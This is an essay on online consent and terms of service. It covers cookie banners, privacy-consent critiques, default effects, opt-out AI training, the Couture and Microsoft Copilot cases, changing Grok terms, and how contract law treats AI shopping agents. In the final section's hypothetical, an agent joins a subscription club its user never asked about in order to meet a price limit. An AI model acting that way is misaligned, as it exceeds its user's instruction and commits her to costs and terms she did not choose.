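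In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues reported three experiments on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. People were most likely to respond to a cookie notice when it appeared at the lower left of the screen. More visitors accepted tracking when they could choose only yes or no than when they had to allow each category of cookie or each company separately. Designs that steered people towards accepting also had a large effect.

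In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used standard consent pop-ups, and judged that only 11.8% met minimal requirements drawn from European law, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. They then tested common designs on 40 people. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen, so that anyone who wanted to refuse had to look for it on another, raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

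Forty people is a small sample, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But nobody's opinion of online tracking depends on whether a button is on the first screen or the second. If a fifth of visitors switch from no to yes when the company hides the button, the company can't use the higher rate to measure what its visitors want. The lower rate isn't entirely reliable either, since some people will press "accept" or "reject" without thinking, just to get rid of the banner.

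The company designs the consent request and usually profits when people accept. It can test several versions and keep the one that gets the most agreement. After enough tests, a high consent rate is better evidence of the company's skill at getting agreement than of what its customers want.

### Solove on fictional consent

Privacy law relies heavily on notice and consent, which lets a company use people's data once it has told them what it will do and they have accepted. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (Susser, 2019) traces the US approach to a broader set of five principles for personal records, which a government committee proposed in 1973. One of them made organisations responsible for the reliability of their data and for preventing its misuse. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, drew up recommendations for websites in 2000, it dropped most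 of these substantive duties and concentrated on procedure, so companies could do more or less what they liked if they announced it and the user went ahead.

In 1998 the commission optimistically told Congress that people could easily exercise choice "by simply clicking a box on the computer screen".

In *Murky Consent*, the legal scholar Solove argues that most privacy consent is a fiction. American law often infers consent when a person fails to opt out or keeps doing business with a company, but he thinks such inaction "signifies nothing". European law requires a positive act, which he considers better but still inadequate. People receive requests from thousands of organisations, sometimes with a separate question for each use of their data, and the more requests they get, the less they think about each one.

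Solove argues that better-drafted privacy notices won't solve the problem. A notice that describes a company's practices accurately is too long and complicated for most people, while one short enough to read is too vague to tell them much. He concludes that people can seldom give meaningful consent to the use of their data, however a company asks for it.

He wants to keep privacy consent. Some people happily exchange their data for a discount, and others want an app to follow their location. If officials decided in advance which uses of data to allow, they would take these choices away. He proposes that judges and regulators recognise "murky consent", something between a yes and a no. It would give a company a weak and limited licence to use data. A regulator could cancel the licence, and the company would owe its users certain duties, including loyalty.

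Solove's proposal fits the evidence better than treating every click as either full consent or no consent. He confines his argument to privacy, but it also matters for AI rule. If a click is too weak to give a company free use of someone's shopping history, it is hard to see how it could give the company a right to make binding decisions about her life. She would need to understand more to consent to that, since she would have to consider decisions that nobody has made yet.

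### Effects that appear after the click

Even a person who read everything would struggle to predict how their data will be used. Susser notes that companies often discover what information is worth only after they have collected it, and Solove points out that even experts can't fully understand what algorithms will do with personal data. The most revealing uses may depend on combining records that were uninteresting on their own.

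Suppose Dana lets her fitness service record her classes and her budgeting app see her payments. Neither record is especially private, but a company that obtained both might notice that she stopped going to classes the month she first paid a clinic, and guess that she was pregnant or ill. It might then show her different advertisements or sell the guess. Even if both privacy policies were accurate and Dana read them carefully, she might have found no mention of this, because the guess became possible only when someone combined the two records.

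Each company could add a sentence saying that it may combine data from any source and draw conclusions from it. Many policies already include a similar one. The sentence would warn Dana that something unknown might happen, and she could perhaps accept that risk knowingly, as people do when they agree to experimental surgery. But a patient has a doctor who can describe the likely outcomes and roughly how often they occur, while Dana has no such adviser and the company may not know the outcomes either.

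### Bietti on consent as a free pass

Solove wants to weaken privacy consent, but Bietti (2020), in *Consent as a Free Pass*, argues that regulators should stop relying on it as the normal way to justify what platforms do. She accepts that consent has moral power in ordinary life, but thinks it depends on background conditions as well as on whether the person acted freely.

Bietti sets out three of the conditions that consent must meet. The thing a person agrees to must be something that consent can make acceptable, their consent must not significantly harm third parties, and the choice must not take place under an objectionable imbalance of power. She argues that consent in the platform economy does not meet these conditions. She thinks, for instance, that people cannot sign away the core of their protection from manipulation. Consent can also affect third parties, since someone who sends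 their DNA to an ancestry website reveals a good deal about their brother, who may never have heard of the company.

Facebook illustrates the problem of power. A new user ticks a box to accept terms that she can scroll past. These terms let the company collect data about her for as long as she is a user and use it for purposes such as targeted advertising. In 2019, German competition authorities objected that Facebook was also combining this data with data from its other services and from outside websites. The user could not negotiate any of this, and her only alternative was to stay off Facebook and perhaps lose touch with people who organised their social lives there.

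Bietti argues that the practice is actively harmful because it makes users responsible for results that nobody could reasonably have chosen. It also makes criticism harder, since anyone who proposes firm limits on data collection seems to be attacking people's freedom to choose. A record of consent therefore gives the platform a "free pass", with less need to explain why its conduct is fair or useful.

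Bietti's condition about power is the most debatable of the three. Almost every consumer deals with companies larger than herself, and most people don't think this invalidates their consent when they buy a train ticket. Bietti therefore needs a way to tell objectionable imbalances from ordinary ones, and people will disagree about where Facebook falls. But her conclusion doesn't depend on every user being confused or trapped, because she is criticising a general practice, which can be a bad basis for regulation even if some users read the terms and like them.

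### OpenAI's defence in the Couture case

Companies use these records of consent in court. In May 2026 Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user in San Diego, sued OpenAI on behalf of herself and other American users. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026), she alleged that tracking code on the ChatGPT website had sent users' private queries and personal identifiers to Meta and Google without the users' knowledge or consent. Her own queries had concerned her health, finances and other sensitive matters. She relied partly on federal and Californian wiretapping laws, under which consent is generally a defence.

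In July OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026) reported OpenAI's argument that Couture had consented to the alleged disclosures by accepting its privacy policy. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user’s privacy suit* (2026), the company says she accepted the policy when she created an account and entered prompts.

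Couture rewrote her complaint before Huff ruled. In the new version, described in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026), she quoted OpenAI's publicity, including a report in which the company called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" and said 40 million people a day consulted it about health. Couture alleged that OpenAI was encouraging people to tell the chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend.

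OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss the suit on August 19. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes its argument that "all of plaintiff's claims are barred" by her consent to terms that expressly said it might disclose prompts to third parties. It also pointed out that Couture used Facebook and Google, whose own policies disclose their data practices, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). Huff tentatively scheduled a hearing for November 2.

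OpenAI's position has some merit. Couture has not proved the alleged disclosures, and the company describes the code as ordinary technology for website analytics and marketing, which many sites use. If its policy clearly said that prompts might go to outside companies, OpenAI behaved better than a firm that hides the practice. Courts would also make business difficult for honest companies if they let every customer escape a policy by saying she hadn't read it.

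But this argument infers a lot from one acceptance. Couture may have wanted help with a medical question and known that OpenAI would have to process it. That does not show she wanted Meta to learn about it too, and given the evidence on reading, a typical user in her position is unlikely to have even considered the possibility. Her Facebook and Google accounts add little support, since she opened them to use other services. Netscape lost in *Specht* after making a similar argument.

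The terms may settle the whole case. In another Californian lawsuit, Facebook users accuse Meta of secretly capturing their "voiceprints", biometric records of how they speak. The judge said that he would review Meta's privacy and use terms and that they would be "controlling", according to Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*. A court that takes this approach may never need to consider whether the practice was good or whether users wanted it.

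### Good reasons for not reading

People can have good reasons to click without reading. Most terms concern events that will probably never happen, such as a lawsuit, and a customer who dislikes a term can't change it. It would be irrational to spend ten minutes studying the liability clause of a free weather app.

People also seem to choose sensibly which licences to open. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open those of small companies and of slightly suspicious products such as free software. They may have trusted large, established companies because a well-known firm has more to lose from a scandal. They may also assume that regulators would have banned any really terrible terms, much as diners eat in restaurants without inspecting the kitchen.

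Some evidence suggests that this trust is justified. In earlier work on 647 software licences, Marotta-Wurgler found that almost all were harsher on buyers than the law's ordinary rules, but not all were as harsh as the law allowed. Something was restraining the sellers, even though almost nobody read the licences. Companies may also write strict terms and then relax them for customers with reasonable complaints, so the text can make a business look worse than it is.

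A defender of standard terms could say that a click expresses trust. The user doesn't know what the document contains, but she knows who wrote it and is willing to go along with it. This often describes what people do accurately, and it gives the click some value. It also limits what the click can cover, because someone who trusts a company to behave decently has not agreed to whatever it might put in the terms.

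Reputation protects customers best when they can see the damage. If a program keeps crashing, its buyers will complain and other shoppers will hear about it. But if a company sells a guess about Dana's health, she may see only some odd advertisements or a higher insurance quote, and never know to blame an app she joined two years earlier. Trust in regulators has a similar weakness if they treat her click as proof that she approved.

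### Keeping the notice without the consent

Susser thinks legislators should keep requiring privacy notices even if consent does so little. He agrees with most of the criticism of privacy consent and wants stronger rules about what companies may do with data. But he argues that the critics have shown only that notices fail to produce informed consent, and a notice may be worth having for other reasons.

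Privacy notices are one of the few established ways to find out what companies do with personal information. They also give regulators something to enforce, since the FTC treats a broken promise in a privacy policy as a deceptive practice. Susser doubted that the US Congress would soon pass the stronger laws that critics want, so giving up a weak protection in the hope of a better one could leave people with neither.

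A notice can be useful even if few customers read it. Newman and Sawicki could compare AI providers' terms because the providers had published them, and Couture's lawyers can test OpenAI's conduct against its own policy. A journalist who finds an alarming clause can warn thousands of people who would never have opened the link. Such publicity sometimes makes companies back down, because their customers have learned what they agreed to.

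## When doing nothing counts as agreeing

Companies claim agreement from people who do nothing, as well as from those who click "I agree" without reading. They may choose a default and assume that everyone who leaves it alone is content with it. Or they may write into their terms that they can change those terms later, and that anyone who keeps using the service accepts the changes.

In contract law, silence doesn't usually count as acceptance. In *Felthouse v Bindley*, an English case from 1862, Paul Felthouse offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that if he heard no more about it, he would consider the horse his. The nephew never replied, but he told an auctioneer to keep the horse out of an upcoming sale, so he evidently meant to accept. The auctioneer sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued. The court held that the uncle had never owned the horse, because he had no right to treat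 his nephew's silence as acceptance.

Online services have a better argument than Felthouse had, because their users keep taking a benefit from them, which the law sometimes treats as acceptance. But that leaves open how much a user's inaction reveals about what she wants.

### Why people leave settings alone

Suppose Dana's email program comes with an AI assistant already switched on. In *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011), Isaac Dinner and colleagues separated three reasons why she might leave it on. One is that turning it off takes effort, since she has to learn that the setting exists and then find it. Another is that she may take the default as a recommendation, assuming the company knows its product and picked what suits most people.

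The last reason is that Dana measures gains and losses from the default. Because the assistant is already on, turning it off means losing its summaries of long emails, whereas if it had been off, turning it on would have meant giving up some privacy. People generally dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, so Dana is likely to keep whichever setting the company chose.

Much of the evidence comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had started to enrol new staff in its retirement savings plan automatically, unless they opted out. About 86% of these new staff took part, compared with 49% of people hired in the year before, who had to sign up themselves. Most of the automatically enrolled staff also kept the 3% savings rate and the cautious fund that their employer had picked, a combination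 hardly anyone had chosen when they had to choose for themselves.

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found an even larger gap in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). In Germany, where people had to register to become organ donors, about 12% had done so. In Austria, where the law counted everyone as a donor unless they objected, the figure was above 99%. Germans and Austrians are unlikely to disagree that much about organ donation. The default also changed actual donations far less than it changed the official record of consent. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that donations were only about 16% higher in opt-out countries, partly because a donation also depends on hospitals and often on relatives.

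Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019). They reported a pooled effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person given an option as the default favours it more strongly than about 75% of people who aren't. The results varied a good deal. Several studies found no clear effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option. The effect was stronger for consumer choices and when people saw the default as advice or as the status quo. AI features in office software and phones seem to fit that description quite well.

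### Defaults that companies can undo

Defaults that regulators require in order to protect people can fail, as the legal scholar Lauren Willis explained in *When Nudges Fail: Slippery Defaults* (2013). Since 2010, American banks have needed a customer's agreement before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card payments, so customers who did nothing would not pay those fees. But the banks earned a great deal from overdrafts and were in regular contact with their customers, so they advertised overdraft cover as protection and warned people about having a card declined. Many customers opted in, especially those who overdrew most often and so had the most to lose.

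Pension defaults last because the employer has no particular reason to talk its staff out of them. A bank that dislikes a default can use its existing contact with customers to persuade or confuse them. In *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (2014), Willis expected the same if the law made websites ask before tracking people. A website could repeat the question at every visit, or withhold a useful feature until the visitor said yes.

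A default that suits the company tends to last much longer than one that suits only the user, because the company won't encourage people to leave a profitable setting. Inaction is therefore a particularly poor guide to what people want from AI services, whose makers choose the original setting and can keep asking anyone who has turned it off to turn it back on.

### Chats used for training

Most AI companies now train their models on users' conversations to improve them, unless a user objects. *Pinterest expands definition of prohibited political advertisement* (2025), part of Open Terms Archive's running log of changes to companies' terms, lists Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, as moving to an opt-out system in August 2025. Anthropic told existing users in a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch for training that was already on. Someone who pressed the button to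 get back to work also allowed training, unless she noticed the switch and turned it off.

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of six AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat) from an EU consumer's point of view. The terms filled 21 documents. Two people went through each service's documents with a codebook of 59 questions, and a team member with experience of legal terms helped them settle disagreements.

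Five of the six companies said they would train models on what users typed and the answers users got, and the only control they offered was a way to opt out. The sixth company, Google, did not include its privacy policy in its terms, so the researchers left that policy out, but they note that an earlier study found a similar arrangement in it. Paying customers also had to opt out, so the companies were not collecting data only in exchange for free service. Anthropic's terms allowed it to train on a conversation even after the user had opted out, if the user rated an answer with a thumbs up or down.

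These findings describe the terms as of November 2025. The companies behind Claude, Le Chat and ChatGPT soon revised some of their documents, but a preliminary check by Pandit and colleagues suggested that several of the main problems remained.

Some people affected may not think of themselves as AI users. According to Open Terms Archive's *Starlink allows third party collaborators to use personal information globally*, customers of the satellite internet provider Starlink now have to opt out if they don't want outside companies to train AI models on their data. A household that signed up for broadband has little reason to look for such a setting.

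Europe's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't let a company treat an untouched setting as consent to the use of personal data. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a box ticked in advance doesn't count as consent either. Pandit and colleagues describe the change to opt-out as a move from consent to "legitimate interest", a separate legal ground that allows a company to use data without consent unless the person's interests outweigh its reasons. This is more candid in one respect, because the company has to argue that its conduct is justified rather than pretend that anybody agreed. But it can't also cite users' inaction as evidence that they approve.

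### Assistants that arrive switched on

Companies have also added AI to programs that people already relied on, as Google and Apple did with Dana's phone and computer. In November 2025 a Gmail user sued Google in California, alleging that the company had turned on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet the month before, and that people had to search their privacy settings to turn it off. Google said the same month that it had not changed anyone's settings and did not train Gemini on the contents of Gmail. According to Google's help pages, Gmail's "smart features" were off by default in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan. Ignoring the setting could therefore leave the features on for a user in Chicago but not for one in Dublin.

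Regulators have looked most closely at Microsoft. On October 31, 2024, the company added Copilot to the home versions of Microsoft 365 in Australia and raised the yearly price from A$109 to A$159 for a Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for a Family plan. Customers could keep their existing features at the old price, without Copilot, by switching to a "Classic" plan.

A year later Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, took Microsoft to court, alleging that it had hidden this option from about 2.7 million customers. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* gives the example of someone who bought a Personal plan in April 2024 and let it renew automatically. She received one email in January 2025 about the new AI features and the price, and another a week before the renewal. Both emails said she could cancel, but neither mentioned Classic. To find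 it, she would have had to open her account page, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next screen. She did nothing, and on April 19 Microsoft charged her A$159.

All three reasons Dinner and colleagues described could have kept her there, but ignorance matters more in this example. A new employee who stays in a pension plan usually knows that she could leave it. If the allegations are right, Microsoft's customers were choosing between paying more and losing Word, so their renewals aren't evidence that they preferred Copilot to an option they had never heard of. The regulator learned of the Classic plan largely from customers who had started to cancel.

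After the regulator filed its case, Microsoft wrote to customers and offered them a switch to Classic with a refund, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. Customers who did nothing would stay on their current subscription. This offer was much fairer because people now knew their alternatives, but the default was still the plan with Copilot.

Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, reported in July that the British competition authority was investigating whether Microsoft had misled customers there in a similar way. The investigation does not establish that Microsoft did so, and in Australia it is for the court to decide whether the emails were misleading.

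### Terms that change after sign-up

An amendment clause applies to people who have already signed up. In its simplest form, it states that the company may revise its terms and that continued use means acceptance. When the company later publishes a new version, it considers a user who opens the app the next day to have agreed to the new terms, even if she only wanted to check a train time.

All six companies in the study by Pandit and colleagues reserve the right to change their terms at any time, and give consumers 30 days to accept the new terms or leave. All six may also change the service without notice. None clearly describes the features it promises, and none guarantees accuracy, performance or stability. A user can at least compare the new terms with the old. But if a company replaced its chatbot's model with one that was worse at translating Polish, a translator who had paid for a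 year would find no term that the company had broken.

The researchers argue that some of these clauses may be unfair under European law, since the annex to the unfair terms directive lists terms that let a seller alter a product without a valid reason. They accept that the outcome depends on the company's stated reason. Companies usually cite improvements or security, which are often good reasons, but the researchers want to know whether the customer benefits.

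American courts have set some limits as well. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a telephone company added an arbitration clause to its contract and posted the new version on its website without telling Joe Douglas, an existing customer. The Ninth Circuit held that the clause did not bind him, because a customer has no duty to keep checking a website for changes to his contract and can't accept an offer he doesn't know about.

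A federal court in Nevada went further in 2012, in a case about the shoe retailer Zappos. Hackers had stolen customers' personal details, the customers sued, and Zappos asked the court to send them to arbitration under its terms of use. Judge Robert Jones refused for two reasons. The terms were a browsewrap behind an obscure link, so the customers had never accepted them. Zappos had also kept the right to change the terms whenever it liked, an "escape hatch" that let it hold customers to arbitration or drop the clause if it preferred to go to court. Lawyers call such a promise to arbitrate illusory, because it doesn't commit the person who makes it to anything. The Fourth Circuit's ruling for the tenants in August 2026 followed similar reasoning.

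The result was different in *Chen v. X Corp.*, which a federal court in New York decided on October 15, 2026. Chen had sued the social network X for closing his account, and X asked the court to move the case to Texas, where its terms required users to sue. According to the ruling, which Goldman quotes at length, the page where Chen signed up had a blue underlined link to the terms near the "Create My Account" button and a statement that creating an account meant agreeing to them. Under those terms, X could make changes, and continued use after notice would count as acceptance. On October 21, 2024, Chen clicked "Got It" on a pop-up announcing updated terms, which contained the Texas clause. The judge found that X had reasonably communicated the updated terms to him and granted the transfer.

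"Got it" usually means that someone has received a message. A person who hates the new terms would press the same button to clear the screen. Goldman points out that the pop-up didn't tell users that pressing the button signalled assent, and he doubts that the argument would succeed against a competent lawyer before an impartial judge. Chen had no lawyer, and he didn't dispute the link or the click.

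X did treat Chen better than Talk America treated Douglas. According to X's *California Terms of Service Report*, the company published the new terms on October 16, 2024, and they took effect on November 15, so Chen had more than three weeks after the pop-up to read them or leave. In the terms for its paid services, X also promises not to apply changes retroactively and to announce material ones in advance. Such promises make a contract less vulnerable to the objection Zappos faced, but they do little to show that someone who stays agrees with the changes.

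### How Grok's terms came to cover agents

An amendment can also expand what a person has supposedly agreed to. In June 2025, SpaceXSI, then called xAI, published terms for Grok that made users responsible for "User Content", meaning both what they typed or uploaded and what Grok produced in reply. The April 2026 version kept that definition, and neither version made users responsible for anything Grok might do on its own.

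On September 9, X told users in *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) that they were responsible for their use of the platform, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". Anyone who used X on or after October 9 would be agreeing to this. X had introduced an earlier set of terms only that January, which it announced in *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

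On October 27 SpaceXSI added "Agentic Actions" to the Grok terms. These include browsing the web, sending messages, changing files and dealing with other companies' services, "including financial institutions". The user is responsible for these actions and any resulting costs, and the company disclaims liability as far as the law allows. The *Grok Bot Terms* of Cursor, an affiliated company, similarly make the customer the "caller of record", solely responsible for phone calls Grok Bot makes on their behalf.

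The terms also changed for people who log in to Grok with their X account. In April, SpaceXSI let them "elect (opt-in)" to bring over their profile, posts and other X data. Under the October terms, they agreed that the company might bring over this data, subject to disclosures. Someone who had never chosen to share that data could therefore have accepted the transfer by continuing to log in.

Suppose a man opened a Grok account in June 2025 to ask for recipes, and has used it every week since without looking at the terms. By November 2026, according to the company, he has accepted responsibility for an AI agent's dealings with his bank. This may not affect him in practice, because he has nothing to be responsible for until he uses the agent features, and turning them on would be a new decision. But if he does turn them on, the company can say that he accepted the risk weeks or months earlier,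 when he was using Grok only for recipes.

He might never have received a direct message about it. Under the amendment clause, which barely changed between June 2025 and October 2026, SpaceXSI promises only to update the "Effective" date at the top of the page when it makes a material change. The October page has a "Last Updated" date there instead. A court that followed *Douglas* would probably want better notice than that. The clause, which treats later use as agreement, also depends on the user having accepted the contract that contains it. According to the judges in their cases, Skaggs and Rose never accepted Grok's terms, so they never accepted that clause.

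Even with perfect notice, a change from a chatbot that answers questions to an agent that moves money would be hard to fit into Llewellyn's blanket assent, which covers only minor terms. These are different products, and understanding the first bargain doesn't mean a user has understood the second. Companies don't always need new wording to make such a change. If the terms cover "the Service" and let the company add features without notice, the same sentence can apply to a much more powerful system a year later.

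### Why leaving gets harder

The amendment clause is based on the assumption that people who object will leave. Whether they leave depends partly on switching costs, which are the time, money and convenience a person gives up by moving to a competitor.

Switching to another assistant is often easy on the first day and gets harder with use. After two years, an assistant may hold Dana's past conversations, her preferences and the instructions she has refined for it. She may be able to download her old chats, but another company's assistant might not make good use of them. Her family may share documents through the same account, and she may have learned to work around the assistant's faults.

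An employer can remove the choice. If a company runs everything on Microsoft 365 or tells staff to use a particular assistant, an employee can't stop using it without risking her job. The employer chose the software and may have negotiated the terms carefully, but the employee's daily use of it isn't evidence that she consented.

Suppose new terms make a service worth $60 a year less to Dana, and a competitor is otherwise just as good. If the change comes in her first week, when switching would cost her perhaps $10 worth of trouble, she leaves. If it comes two years later, when switching would cost $150, she stays because she doesn't expect to recover that soon enough to bother. She dislikes the terms equally in both cases, so her staying shows only that the change bothers her less than switching would. The longer she has been a customer, the more the company can worsen its terms before she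 leaves.

People seem to accept quite large losses rather than switch. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), Ben Handel studied the health plans that a large American company offered its staff. A price change left one plan worse than another for some employees, whether they stayed healthy or fell ill, yet many of them kept it. He estimated that the average employee behaved as though switching cost about $2,000. Part of that is presumably inattention, and health insurance is more tedious than most software. But someone who forgoes that much money out of inertia could easily keep using an app whose new terms she dislikes.

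The ACCC made a similar point about Microsoft. Its chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said that the Office programs were essential in many people's lives and that the whole bundle had few substitutes, so many customers would not cancel lightly. Economists would add that competition can still protect customers with high switching costs if companies have to compete for new customers and offer everyone the same terms. This protection is real while a market is growing, but it weakens once most people have an assistant, because a company then has fewer new customers to win and more to gain from those unlikely to leave.

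### In defence of defaults and amendments

Companies can't avoid setting defaults. A phone has hundreds of settings, and hardly anyone wants to go through them all before making a call. Email companies switched on AI spam filters for almost everybody without asking, and few people would rather have had to find and install one themselves. The same is true of automatic security updates. A company that leaves a feature off is also making a choice for its users, and some of them will never discover something they would have liked.

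The classic studies support this defence better than critics sometimes admit, because they suggest that people who do nothing may agree as well as disagree. In an online experiment, Johnson and Goldstein also found that 42% of participants agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Most people apparently wanted to donate, including many who would not have opted in. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues reported a similar result for pensions in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009). When a company required new staff to choose, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when they had to sign up on their own initiative.

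Training AI on users' chats may not pass the same test. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many apps had tracked people by default until then, but most estimates put the share who agreed when asked well below half. The wording of Apple's question probably discouraged some people from agreeing, and advertising is not the same as AI training. Still, a company that says its users are happy to share their conversations could check by asking a sample of them, with no answer preselected.

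There is also a good case for amendment clauses. A service that lasts ten years has to respond to new laws, new kinds of fraud and new products. If every user had to sign each change, one user who didn't respond could leave the service running under two sets of rules, and after a few changes it might have dozens. Many amendments favour users or make no difference to them, and users would probably find requests to approve every one more annoying than useful.

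Like Easterbrook's defence of unread terms, these arguments rest on what is good for people, or on what they would have chosen, rather than on whether they agreed. An employer can defend automatic enrolment by arguing that most staff want a pension, lose little by being in the plan and can leave with a phone call. Microsoft could defend a free, easily removed Copilot similarly. But predicting that people would agree doesn't mean they have agreed, and such predictions become less reliable the less experience people have of what they are being asked to accept. Researchers can find out what people choose when they must decide about a pension. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether people would give an AI system lasting power over their affairs, and the fact that they left a setting unchanged doesn't provide it.

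## When an AI agent accepts terms for its user

When Dana presses "Continue" or closes a banner, the terms or a link to them are at least in front of her. An AI agent can accept terms on a page she never opens, and the company may have the same record as if she had clicked the button herself. Lawyers don't yet agree on when such a click binds her.

### Buying a coffee machine

Suppose Dana installs a shopping agent in November. She accepts its provider's terms, connects her bank card and lets it make purchases of up to $200 without asking her. She now has a contract with the provider and has given the agent fairly broad permission, but she has no agreement with any shop.

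A week later Dana tells the agent to buy her mother a coffee machine for under $150, delivered by Friday. This instruction is much narrower than the permission. She has chosen a product, a price limit and a date, and left the model and the shop to the agent.

The agent finds a suitable machine for $159. Members of the shop's coffee club pay $139. Membership is free for the first month and then costs $18 a month. Under the club's terms, an AI system picks each month's coffee, members must take disputes to arbitration, and the shop can change the terms later. The shop has made an offer, but nobody has accepted it yet.

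The agent joins the club and buys the machine for $139. The shop's log now records that Dana accepted the order, the shop's general terms and the club's terms. She did ask for the machine, and she could have guessed that the shop had some general terms, so Llewellyn might say she gave blanket assent to the ordinary ones. But nobody asked her about the club, even though the agent had to join it to buy this machine within her limit.

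In January the shop emails its members to say that its AI may now send them extra products and charge up to $40 a month for these, and that staying in the club counts as acceptance. Dana lets the same agent sort her email, and it files the message under "Promotions". The shop can claim that she joined, received notice and didn't object, although she has never seen either version of the terms.

### The agent as a tool

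The simplest legal account treats the agent as a tool, like a browser, and its clicks as Dana's own. American statutes give this account some support. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing what they do. Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. Most online shops already sell automatically, so Dana's purchase could be a contract of this kind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that shopping agents can probably make binding purchases under the Act. The federal E-SIGN Act also lets electronic agents form contracts if their actions are "legally attributable" to the person concerned, but it leaves courts to decide when they are.

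The model law lets people cancel some mistaken transactions if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this applies to AI agents and notes that companies can't remove the right by contract. But the provision covers a person's own slip when dealing with someone else's system, such as ordering ten machines instead of one, so it may not help Dana if her own agent makes the mistake.

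English law gives less relief for mistakes. Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* explains that one side's mistake doesn't usually void a contract unless the other side knew about it. When software makes the deal, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known and believed, and let the trades stand. This approach is harder to apply to an AI agent, because its developer doesn't specify in advance how it will respond to each offer.

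In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit adopted a version of the tool account in a case about computer access. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that a district judge granted Amazon an injunction in March, reasoning that an agent may break the law by entering a customer's account against the website's wishes, even with the customer's permission. The Ninth Circuit reversed her decision. It described the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026), which meant that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

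The judges relied partly on how the product worked. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions for navigating the site. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers. The judges did not need to decide whether an agent's click can accept a contract, because Amazon's claims in the appeal rested on anti-hacking laws.

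The tool account handles clicks better than notice. If Dana's agent works from the page's underlying code, it can process pale grey text as easily as black, so the faint notice that helped Skaggs might not help her. But on this account the agent has no knowledge to pass on to her, and she didn't see the notice herself. A court could say that she had a chance to look and chose to send software instead. That seems fair for the machine she ordered, but less fair for a club she had no reason to expect.

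### The agent as a representative

The main alternative is agency law, the rules for people who act for others, such as a buyer who bids for a collector at an auction. The buyer has actual authority to do what the collector has allowed. He may also have apparent authority, if the collector has given the auction house good reason to believe the buyer can bid for him. Even if the buyer has neither, the collector can approve the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification.

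On this account, Dana's agent had actual authority to buy the machine. It is less clear whether it had authority to join the club. The fee is well below her $200 limit, but she asked for a single purchase, and a human assistant would probably have checked before starting a subscription. The shop could argue that the agent had apparent authority, since Dana had given it her card and the shop couldn't see her instruction. If she later notices the charge and keeps drinking the coffee, a court may decide that she ratified the membership.

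The software can't be an agent in this legal sense, because it isn't a legal person. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that the company providing the software might be the customer's agent instead, and so liable if it exceeds its authority. To decide how far that authority went, a court would look at what the company had told merchants, including any disclaimers. In Britain, Crockford and Ryan's *AI agents* (2025) warns developers that merely using the word "agent" may have unintended legal implications.

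European lawyers reach a similar position through different reasoning. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, describes the software as a means of expressing somebody's will. The software's click generally binds the user only within the authority she gave it, except in cases of apparent authority. She can still invoke the usual grounds for escaping a contract, such as mistake, fraud and duress.

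The European Union is building a way for shops to check that authority. Under its updated digital identity rules, eIDAS 2, a person's digital wallet could hold an official statement that an agent may spend up to €100 for her. If Dana's statement had ruled out subscriptions, the shop could hardly claim it believed she had allowed one. Rida cautions that the system is still being introduced, and concludes that a person is always the one who consents. That conclusion is right about whom the law can hold to a contract, but it doesn't mean anyone considered the club's terms.

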